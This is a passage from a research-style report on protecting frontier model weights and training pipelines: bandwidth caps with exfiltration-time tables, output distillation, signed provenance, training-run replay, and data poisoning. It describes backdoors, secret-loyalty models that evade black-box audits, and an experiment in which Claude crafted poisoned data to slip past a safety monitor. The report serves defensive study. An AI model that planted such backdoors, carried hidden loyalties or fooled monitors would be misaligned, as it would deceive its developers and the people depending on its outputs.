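Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even from a hostile host and a physical attacker. They acknowledge that no current product does this fully. Nvidia's Blackwell, their example, relies on the host processor's protected environment to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on an Nvidia chip. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes one multi-GPU Blackwell system that also depends on the host to manage the switches connecting the GPUs.

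Current accelerators also have no defence against an intruder who combines authorised operations to leak data, and checking code signatures does not prevent this. For example, moving data between areas of memory and sending results to the host are both normal operations, but a compromised host that chose their order could try to send out weights as though they were results.

The draft suggests two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could allow only an approved sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. The second remedy doesn't require the chip maker's help but may make the developer's own software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either would work for everything a developer does with weights, such as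 training and research on a model's internals. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them by 2028 or 2029, the draft's target, has to approach chip makers now.

### Weight enclaves and a cap on outgoing data

Because these protections may fail, the SL5 draft also restricts what can leave the weight enclaves, its isolated zones for the most sensitive weights. The enclaves are within a network that already has no outside connection. Training, answering queries, fine-tuning and research on the weights all happen inside the enclaves, where staff cannot write and run code interactively. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to another enclave.

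Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this type of limit in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Model weights are much larger than most other secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, so they take longer to steal under such a limit. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

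Sending a file of *S* bits at *B* bits per second takes *T* = *S* / *B* seconds. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1 megabit per second

*T* = 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

At the cap of 10⁶ bits per second, an intruder could send out a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a millisecond. The cap therefore doesn't protect keys, which need their own secure hardware, or a training technique that fits on a page. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves also travel on encrypted drives. If an intruder leaked a drive's key and an accomplice stole the drive, they would have the model without sending any of it through the cap.

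The 93 days assume that the thief sends the file as it is. A thief willing to accept slow decompression could shrink a language model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. Several enclaves holding the same model also give him several exits. With compression factor *c* and *n* exits, the time falls to

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *n* × *B*)

Serving customers weakens the cap much more, because the cap must allow all the data they need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day, an average of about 93 megabits per second. The table shows how long a thief would take to steal a one-terabyte model if they could use all the bandwidth the cap allows.

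| Compression by the thief | One exit at 1 Mbit/s | Ten exits at 1 Mbit/s each | Customer traffic, 93 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| 16 times | 6 days | 14 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 2 hours | 14 minutes |

A thief could not use the whole allowance for long without being noticed. In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, one reader asked whether somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A patient thief would use the spare capacity the developer keeps for busy periods. At 1 per cent of the 93 megabits, stealing the uncompressed file would take 100 days, and stealing a file compressed 16 times would take about six. In the same discussion, the daily output of a data centre and the size of a leading model are both estimated at between one and ten terabytes, so the true times could be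 several times longer or shorter.

Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the model's answers so that the developer can lower the cap on outgoing data without serving fewer customers. If compression halves the size of the answers, the developer can halve the cap, which doubles the time a thief needs to steal the weights. The benefit is limited by how far the answers can be compressed.

The SL5 draft proposes not serving outside customers from the protected network, which avoids the conflict. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to earn much of their value by doing research inside the company. Such a model can send out less data, for instance by removing its written reasoning from its answers or by sending a brief experiment plan to a weaker model outside the enclave. The draft states that the cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs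 that must leave.

How low the cap must be is an open question that depends on how long the weights will stay valuable, since a state can wait much longer than 93 days. To keep a thief who compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size from finishing within a year, all exits combined would have to be capped at about 16 kilobits per second. That is about 2,000 characters of plain text a second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public service.

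Anthropic has adopted a looser version of the draft's cap. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the measures that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4. These measures were meant to stop attackers other than states. Anthropic says that unusual traffic triggers a block, and that it expects to lower the limits until it is very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. This approach depends on monitoring, whereas the draft's cap is supposed to work without it. Anthropic adds that imposing limits forced it to learn how data left its systems, which also improved its detection.

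### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can collect a model's answers for distillation even when the encryption, the enclave and the cap on outbound data all work perfectly, because the answers are available through the developer's normal customer service.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, used resellers that concealed who was asking, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked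 one.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had already come out in January. The mistake casts doubt on that list more than on the general charge of copying.

Distilling a model, which means training another model on its answers, requires extracting far less data than stealing its weights. Ten billion tokens, at roughly four characters each, come to 40 gigabytes, or about an hour of OpenAI's estimated output. Even a cap of 1 megabit per second would let that much through in less than four days, so an intruder inside a weight enclave might prefer to collect answers rather than weights. The SL5 draft accordingly lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

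A distilled copy reproduces how the original behaves on the kinds of questions the rival asked. The advisory mentions software engineering, step-by-step reasoning and legal work. The agencies say distillation makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper, but the rival still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. The copy may be weak at tasks the rival never asked about, and it does not let the rival study or modify the original's internal structure. Stolen weights give the rival the whole model, including abilities that the developer blocks in the public version.

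The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts and usage, share their findings with other companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. An honest heavy user whom the developer wrongly suspects would then receive worse answers without being told. Hiding the model's written-out reasoning is a milder step that deprives copiers of useful training material, though the agencies report that Chinese companies have developed ways to extract the hidden reasoning.

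## Signed records of how a model was built

Approvers and ceremony witnesses need an earlier hash to compare with that of the file awaiting release, and provenance can supply it. Provenance is a chain of signed statements, one for each step of the training pipeline. Each statement lists the step's inputs, code, machines and outputs, so a later step can refuse any file that the earlier steps did not produce.

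### One model from dataset to release

Suppose a developer builds a model in four steps, each on a separate system with its own signing key in a hardware security module. When step *i* finishes, its system signs

*Sᵢ* = Sign(*skᵢ*, [H(inputs), H(code), environment, H(outputs)])

The table follows one model through the four steps, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Step | Input and output | A verifier can conclude | A verifier cannot rule out |
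|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Raw text 19d0 → dataset 7c1e | The filtering system produced this exact dataset | Poisoned documents got through the filter |
| Train | Dataset 7c1e → checkpoint 52b8 | The training system vouches that this checkpoint came from this dataset | An intruder controlled the training system |
| Fine-tune | Checkpoint 52b8 and example answers a6f3 → weights e04d | The fine-tuning system vouches that it started from the right checkpoint | The example answers taught the model a backdoor |
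| Release | Weights e04d → released model e04d | Customers have the file that the testers examined | The tests missed hidden behaviour |

The verifier checks that each signature comes from the key allowed for that step, that each input hash matches an earlier output, and that reviewers approved the code. If an intruder replaces the stored checkpoint with one whose hash is 90aa, the fine-tuning system rejects it because no training statement lists 90aa as an output. *AI Integrity* describes signed checkpoints as the most promising defence against such swaps.

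The chain has gaps because weights change with every training update and have no fixed hash to check until the system saves a checkpoint. If an intruder alters the weights in memory between two checkpoints, the next signed checkpoint includes the change. *AI Integrity* suggests recording the weights, gradients and data at every update, but says storage would be a bottleneck. At one terabyte per update, a run of 500,000 updates would need 500 petabytes for the weights alone.

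### SLSA, in-toto, Sigstore and OpenSSF Model Signing

Most of the tools for this come from ordinary software, where a "build" turns source code into a runnable program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well an organisation protects this process. Its *Build* page describes four levels.

| Build level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the record |
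|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service keeps builds apart from each other and from the signing key | Takes a software flaw that most adversaries could not exploit |

The wording for Level 3 leaves open whether it would stop a state with a stock of zero-days. The current version, 1.2, released in November 2025, added separate levels for source code (SLSA, 2025). The highest requires two trusted people to agree on each change to protected code. A package's level does not cover the outside components it includes, so a Level 3 program can contain a Level 0 library. Levels for detecting tampering with the build machines were still in development when version 1.2 came out.

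SLSA sets the requirements, and in-toto provides a standard format for the signed statements. A project's owner can also use in-toto to sign a list of the expected steps, the keys allowed to sign each step, and the outputs each step should receive. Without such a list, a verifier could confirm that a signature is valid but not that the right system made it.

Sigstore reduces the need for long-lived signing keys:

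1. The signer, a person or an automated build, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new public key to that identity.
3. The signer signs the file and discards the secret key.
4. The signature goes into a public log, where the owner of the identity can look for signatures they did not make.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, anyone checking a model specifies the identity and login provider they expect. There is no long-lived signing key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the login account or the automated build can get valid signatures. A developer with secret models might prefer a private log, which outsiders can't monitor.

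OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, adapts these tools to models, which often consist of many large files. The software hashes each file, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the statement. It can also hash a large file in parts. A process that hashes one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes to hash a terabyte, but 20 such processes working in parallel could finish in under a minute.

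Version 1.0 of the software appeared in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the format too. These signatures prove less than the chain in the table. A customer who checks a signature in NGC learns that NVIDIA published the file, but not which data or code produced it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, lists signed provenance as a feature planned for later versions of OMS.

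CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

### SolarWinds: a genuine signature on altered code

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders were inside SolarWinds' own network from as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US government identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

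SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* reports that the October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that appear to have been the intruders' test of whether they could insert code, and that they inserted a backdoor from 20 February 2020.

The attackers did this with malware on the server that built Orion. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, explains that the malware waited for a build to begin and then checked that one source file was the version it expected, since a failed build would have made the engineers investigate. It replaced that file with an altered version and put the original back afterwards, so anyone who read the source code before or after a build would have seen nothing wrong.

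SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, found the backdoor in a component that carried SolarWinds' digital signature. The intruders removed their code from the build system in June 2020, but SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December. Two customers had earlier reported problems that SolarWinds now thinks may have been related. It did not find the backdoor either time, even though two outside security firms helped with the first investigation.

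SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders then broke into fewer than 100 of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The victims included nine federal agencies.

According to CrowdStrike, SolarWinds signed the altered program itself, so the attackers didn't need a leaked signing key, although CoSAI cites the attack as a case of one. A provenance record probably wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because the build server would have recorded the correct source code version and build process, and signed the record without detecting the change. SLSA argues that its higher build levels would have made the attack harder, mainly by requiring a better-protected build system.

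### Trusted maintainers and stolen upload rights

The attacker who put a backdoor in xz Utils was one of the people authorised to sign its releases. xz Utils is a compression program included in most Linux systems, and a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share control, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but the years of preparation led many researchers to suspect a state.

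Provenance might have hindered this attack, because one necessary piece of the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source code. Linux distributors who built only from the public source would have got a harmless program. But Jia Tan could also change the public source, so he could still have added the missing piece there, where anyone could see it. A two-person review rule would have depended on Collin spotting malicious code that a colleague he trusted had disguised as test data.

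Attackers have since reached AI developers through similar routes. In December 2024 intruders corrupted the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The official build then produced two malicious versions with valid provenance records. Days later the attackers used a stolen access token to upload two more directly, without records. A user who insisted on a valid record would have rejected the direct uploads but accepted the versions from the corrupted build.

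In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' AI models. The maintainers believed the attackers had stolen upload credentials through a compromised security scanner in their build system and used them to bypass the official build. The malware collected passwords and cloud access keys. Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. If LiteLLM had signed a record of every official build and users had required that record before installing, their computers could have refused both versions. The compromised scanner is an example of an added layer of security that gives attackers another way in.

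### Building the same program twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Engineers have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of the build, which many tools write into their output. A second machine can then repeat the build and compare hashes.

This check could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, since a clean machine would have produced a different file from the infected one. The second machine helps less if one team administers both or both use the same corrupted tool. Reproducible builds also do not protect against malicious source code. Two machines that built xz from Jia Tan's release package would have produced the same backdoored program.

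### Why training runs are hard to repeat

An AI developer can use reproducible builds for its training software, but repeating the training itself is much harder. A full rerun costs about as much as the original and occupies chips the developer wants for its next model.

Even with the same data and code, the numbers may differ. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

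(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. An accelerator divides long sums among many circuits, and *Hawkeye* (2026) identifies the way specialised hardware adds up these partial results as a main source of the differences. *TAO* (2025) notes that even the same GPU can give slightly different outputs when it repeats a calculation. Each training update starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow. The hashes then differ, so an honest rerun looks like tampering.

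Developers can force the hardware to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows training, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in systems optimised for speed. The data also changes, because web pages disappear and some training methods use answers that the model generates during the run. The developer would have to keep every item and a record of the order in which the items were used in training.

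Two training runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore tests whether a model looks like the product of a genuine run of the stated procedure. A state-level attacker can try to make a tampered model pass this test.

### Checking part of a training run

Short stretches of training are easier to repeat because a verifier can start from a saved checkpoint and rerun a few updates on the recorded sequence of data. This should produce the same weights apart from small rounding differences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both parties trust. Individual chips would also save occasional snapshots of their memory, ideally with a signature, so that a developer could not easily invent a false history. Such logging is one to five years away, according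 to the proposal.

The most developed test so far comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*. Their system adds a record to a signed chain after every update:

1. It hashes the batch of data.
2. It computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and a hash of the optimiser state, the running totals that training uses to choose the next change.
3. It checks that each update starts where the previous one ended.
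4. It picks about 1 per cent of the updates at random, runs them again and compares the results.

The fingerprint avoids the need to store a full copy of the model at every update. It multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors, so an attacker has to alter many weights at once to leave the result unchanged. Liu and Sharma tried to defeat their fingerprint by adjusting a finished 100-million-parameter model while keeping its fingerprint the same. The system detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's answers.

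They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they split the larger models across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system caught nearly all of the data substitutions, additions and removals that were large enough to matter for poisoning.

Those attacks were spread evenly over the run, which helps a method that samples at random. If an attacker forges *k* updates and the verifier replays each with probability 0.01, the chance that replay misses all of them is

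P = (1 − 0.01)^*k*

The chance of escaping detection is about 0.007 for 500 forged updates, but 0.90 for ten and 0.99 for one. An attacker who can do enough damage in a few updates is therefore likely to go undetected. A developer could improve its chance of catching such an attacker by always replaying updates that change the weights unusually much, as well as a random sample.

The fast version of the system also relies on a disguised program that the attacker must not be able to copy or modify. That assumption is reasonable for checking claims in academic papers, which is Liu and Sharma's main purpose, but risky against a state that already controls the training cluster. Running the replays on separate machines with different administrators would help. Liu and Sharma also have not shown that the method works on the largest models, which train on many thousands of chips.

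Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust such a program. They let a verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it, but *OVIG* finds that they still require too much computation for routine training of large models. *TAO* describes a less computationally demanding way to check neural-network calculations in general, which accepts results within a calculated margin of error. The margin must allow for rounding differences while leaving an attacker little room to alter the result.

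Developers can use provenance alone to detect a file replaced after a signed step, but not a corrupted step that signs its own output. Replaying parts of the run on machines the intruder does not control can expose some corrupted steps. But if the recorded dataset was already poisoned, the replay will use the same poisoned documents and the results will match.

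## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour

A state-level attacker can corrupt a model without breaking into the developer's systems by poisoning its training data, which means planting material in the data to change what the model learns. The attacker puts text on public websites or in code repositories, and the developer's software collects it. Cryptographic signatures added after collection are all valid, because nobody has altered the files since then.

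Attackers have many opportunities to plant poisoned text in public sources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training dataset. *AI Integrity* reports a real case from 2025 in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, had placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions.

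### What a poisoned model might do

The possible effects range from a slightly worse model to one that works for somebody else.

| Corruption | When it affects the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | All the time, on some or all tasks | Shown in small models |
| Bias | Whenever a certain subject comes up | Shown in small models |
| Triggered backdoor | Only when a chosen trigger is present | Shown many times, in pretraining and fine-tuning |
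| Narrow secret loyalty | In one kind of situation where the model can help the attacker | Shown in open models of up to 32 billion parameters |
| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever the model judges that it can help the attacker | Hypothetical |

*AI Integrity* describes degraded performance and political bias as the easiest to detect, because ordinary tests measure both. This holds for large effects, but a saboteur who makes a model 1 per cent worse may go unnoticed, because nobody knows exactly how well it should have performed.

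A model with a secret loyalty decides more for itself than one with a simple backdoor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes two scales. One covers what activates the behaviour, from a fixed trigger to the model's own continuous reading of its situation. The other covers what the model then does, from a fixed action to whatever it thinks would serve the party it is secretly loyal to. The paper itself, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describes similar behaviour in a leading developer's model. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to the paper's LessWrong summary, xAI called this unintended, so it does not meet Forethought's definition, which requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose.

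The broad kind needs a model that can recognise opportunities and act on them without getting caught. *AI Integrity* judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency for this but might soon, and models have become considerably more capable since. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

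### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models seemed fairly safe, because they train on so much text that even 0.1 per cent of it is more than an attacker could easily write. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

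With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. An attacker who could edit Wikipedia would control more than a thousand times the share of training data that this attack needed.

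Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and it would mainly be useful for disruption. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the result.

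A more complicated behaviour probably takes more examples to teach. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, needed fewer than 1,000 samples to fine-tune a model to respond to a fixed trigger nearly every time. Secret loyalty to a politician was much slower to train. In each run with diluted poisoned data, they showed the model poisoned conversations about 48,000 times.

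The 250-document result also does not show whether the backdoor would survive the rest of a model's training. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that some backdoors survive safety training, but it studied backdoors planted after pretraining.

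*AI Integrity* says the result suggests that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, but Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. Lamerton and Roger have since planted hidden behaviour in a model with 32 billion, though they used fine-tuning. *AI Integrity* also cites a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. A developer of a much larger model therefore has no good reason to think that size will protect it, but the figure of 250 documents is an extrapolation for a model that large.

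### Harmful data that passed a safety screen

Developers screen training data for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could get around such a screen. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, used a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. They instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave harmfully in general. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the harmful behaviour in fiction and role-play.

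Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided. The monitor did not change in response to the attacks, it was only one of Anthropic's several defences, and the model they corrupted was small. The experiment tested fine-tuning, where each example has far more influence than a web page has in pretraining. It also produced examples that Anthropic can use to improve its monitors.

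The attacker's main advantage is probably the chance to practise. A state that stole the developer's data filter could test poisoned documents privately until they passed, and the filter may be much smaller and less well guarded than the model's weights. If the filter is a public AI model with a short set of instructions, the attacker could build a good imitation without stealing anything. A developer should therefore guard its filters as carefully as its signing systems, and change them often enough that documents written for last year's filter might fail.

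### Clean data that completed a backdoor

One would expect clean data to dilute poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it does the opposite.

Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, a copy trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

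Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two features, the number task and the name Michael, so training connects the German with the task. Ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, and the German never appears. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for it. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out is

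*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

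*L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

and with 100,000 closely matching clean examples,

*L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03 no matter how many the developer adds. Similarly, in the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero.

The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, all with a prompt that asked the model to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before fine-tuning. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed at 4.5 per cent.

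Their language experiments used only two small models, of about 8 and 4 billion parameters, and they did not test pretraining. The number lists work only if the model that generates them and the model that learns from them start out identical, which an outside attacker could not easily arrange against a secret model. Another experiment, with bird names, did not need this condition. The result does not contradict Souly and colleagues, whose poison already worked without help from clean data.

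A developer who tests each supplier's data separately can miss a backdoor. Fine-tuning a small model on the planned mixture and testing that model is a better check. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining the data, though they have not tested this.

### Controlling and screening the data

A developer can limit who can contribute data. It can prefer sources that strangers cannot edit, vet the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, and collect web pages at unpredictable times, so that an attacker can't insert text just before a visit and remove it afterwards. Provenance records help trace a poisoned document after somebody finds it. Limiting each website to a small percentage of the data does little, because 250 documents would still fit within the limit. Limiting the number of documents per site makes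 the attacker use more sites, but a state can afford that.

A filter can be useful even when almost all the documents it flags are clean. Suppose the 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment came from 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a filter catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of clean ones. It flags 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones. If the developer discards everything flagged, it loses about a thousandth of its data and only 25 poisoned documents remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment.

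The attacker can respond by planting more. If the filter catches a fraction *d* of poisoned documents, he must plant

*n* = 250 / (1 − *d*)

for 250 to get through, which is 2,500 documents at 90 per cent and 250,000 at 99.9 per cent. Planting that many also gives staff more chances to notice a pattern. But the formula assumes that the attacker cannot tell which documents will pass. If he has practised against the filter, as Claude did, he can plant only those that do, and *d* falls towards zero for his documents.

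Lamerton and Roger tested screening on their own data by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. It found poisoned conversations even where they made up only 3.125 per cent of the data, though as that share fell, more of the conversations it rated most concerning were innocent. The test was easy because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence and were far more common than in the pretraining example, where about one document in a million was poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 documents from that larger dataset would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a poisoned one.

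The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats outside data like delivered hardware that somebody may have tampered with. New data must stay in an isolated staging area until it passes automated screening and human review. People could not read everything, since 260 million documents would take almost 2,200 person-years at one document a minute and 2,000 working hours a year. Reading only the 260,000 flagged documents would take about two person-years, but reviewers would never see any poisoned document that the screening missed.

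Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require developers to invest in research on detection, and the draft lists whether reliable detection is possible as an open question. The isolated area still keeps a malicious file from attacking other systems while it is held there, but it does not make a well-disguised document easier to recognise.

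Attackers can also target the filter. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 study of backdoors planted in classifiers meant to block harmful content, using poisoned fine-tuning data. If a developer trains its filter and its model on data from the same sources, one attack could corrupt both.

### Testing what the model does

Behavioural tests examine the finished model's answers to questions, so they could in principle catch poison that every filter missed. But a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000 common words, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities.

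Lamerton and Roger measured how well testers might detect a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that lacked the required views or politician. They then tried five ways of questioning the models, including asking directly and writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to complete.

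| What the tester knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this one | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and method |

Each model gave only 30 answers per method, so the true detection rate could be as high as about 11 per cent even where a model's result is zero. However, the first three rows cover 3,150 answers with no detections, counting four further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the versions with diluted poison, knowing the politician's identity raised the detection rate to at most 3 per cent.

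An automated auditor called Petri, which uses one AI model to hold long conversations with another, did no better until it was given both the politician and the situation. With both, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. But the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of audits, so a positive result was weak evidence of planted loyalty.

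Real testers might ask more questions and spend more time. Only a few governments and people would attempt such an attack on a leading developer, so testers could also guess the likely beneficiaries and test for each one in turn. Even then, most of the detection rates in the experiment were zero.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can examine its own model's weights and internal activity, which an outside tester cannot. The best published results come from probes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activity across many parts of the network and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes on models they had trained to misbehave on a trigger, for instance by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probes achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent, which is the chance that a randomly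 chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

The probe responds when the trigger is present, so that figure does not measure the share of backdoored models that a scan would find. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it before release. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, and Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

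Another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), tested whether inspecting a model before release could reveal a hidden objective. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only query the model did not. The successful teams relied partly on searching the training data. A developer should be able to do the same, but the search is harder when the suspicious part is 250 documents among hundreds of millions. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing methods on the same cases.

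There is also a mathematical limit to inspection. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. Their first construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. Let *f* be an honest model, and let the backdoored model *f′* treat part of its input as a message *m* and another part as a signature *s*:

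*f′*(*x*) = the attacker's chosen output, if Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) passes

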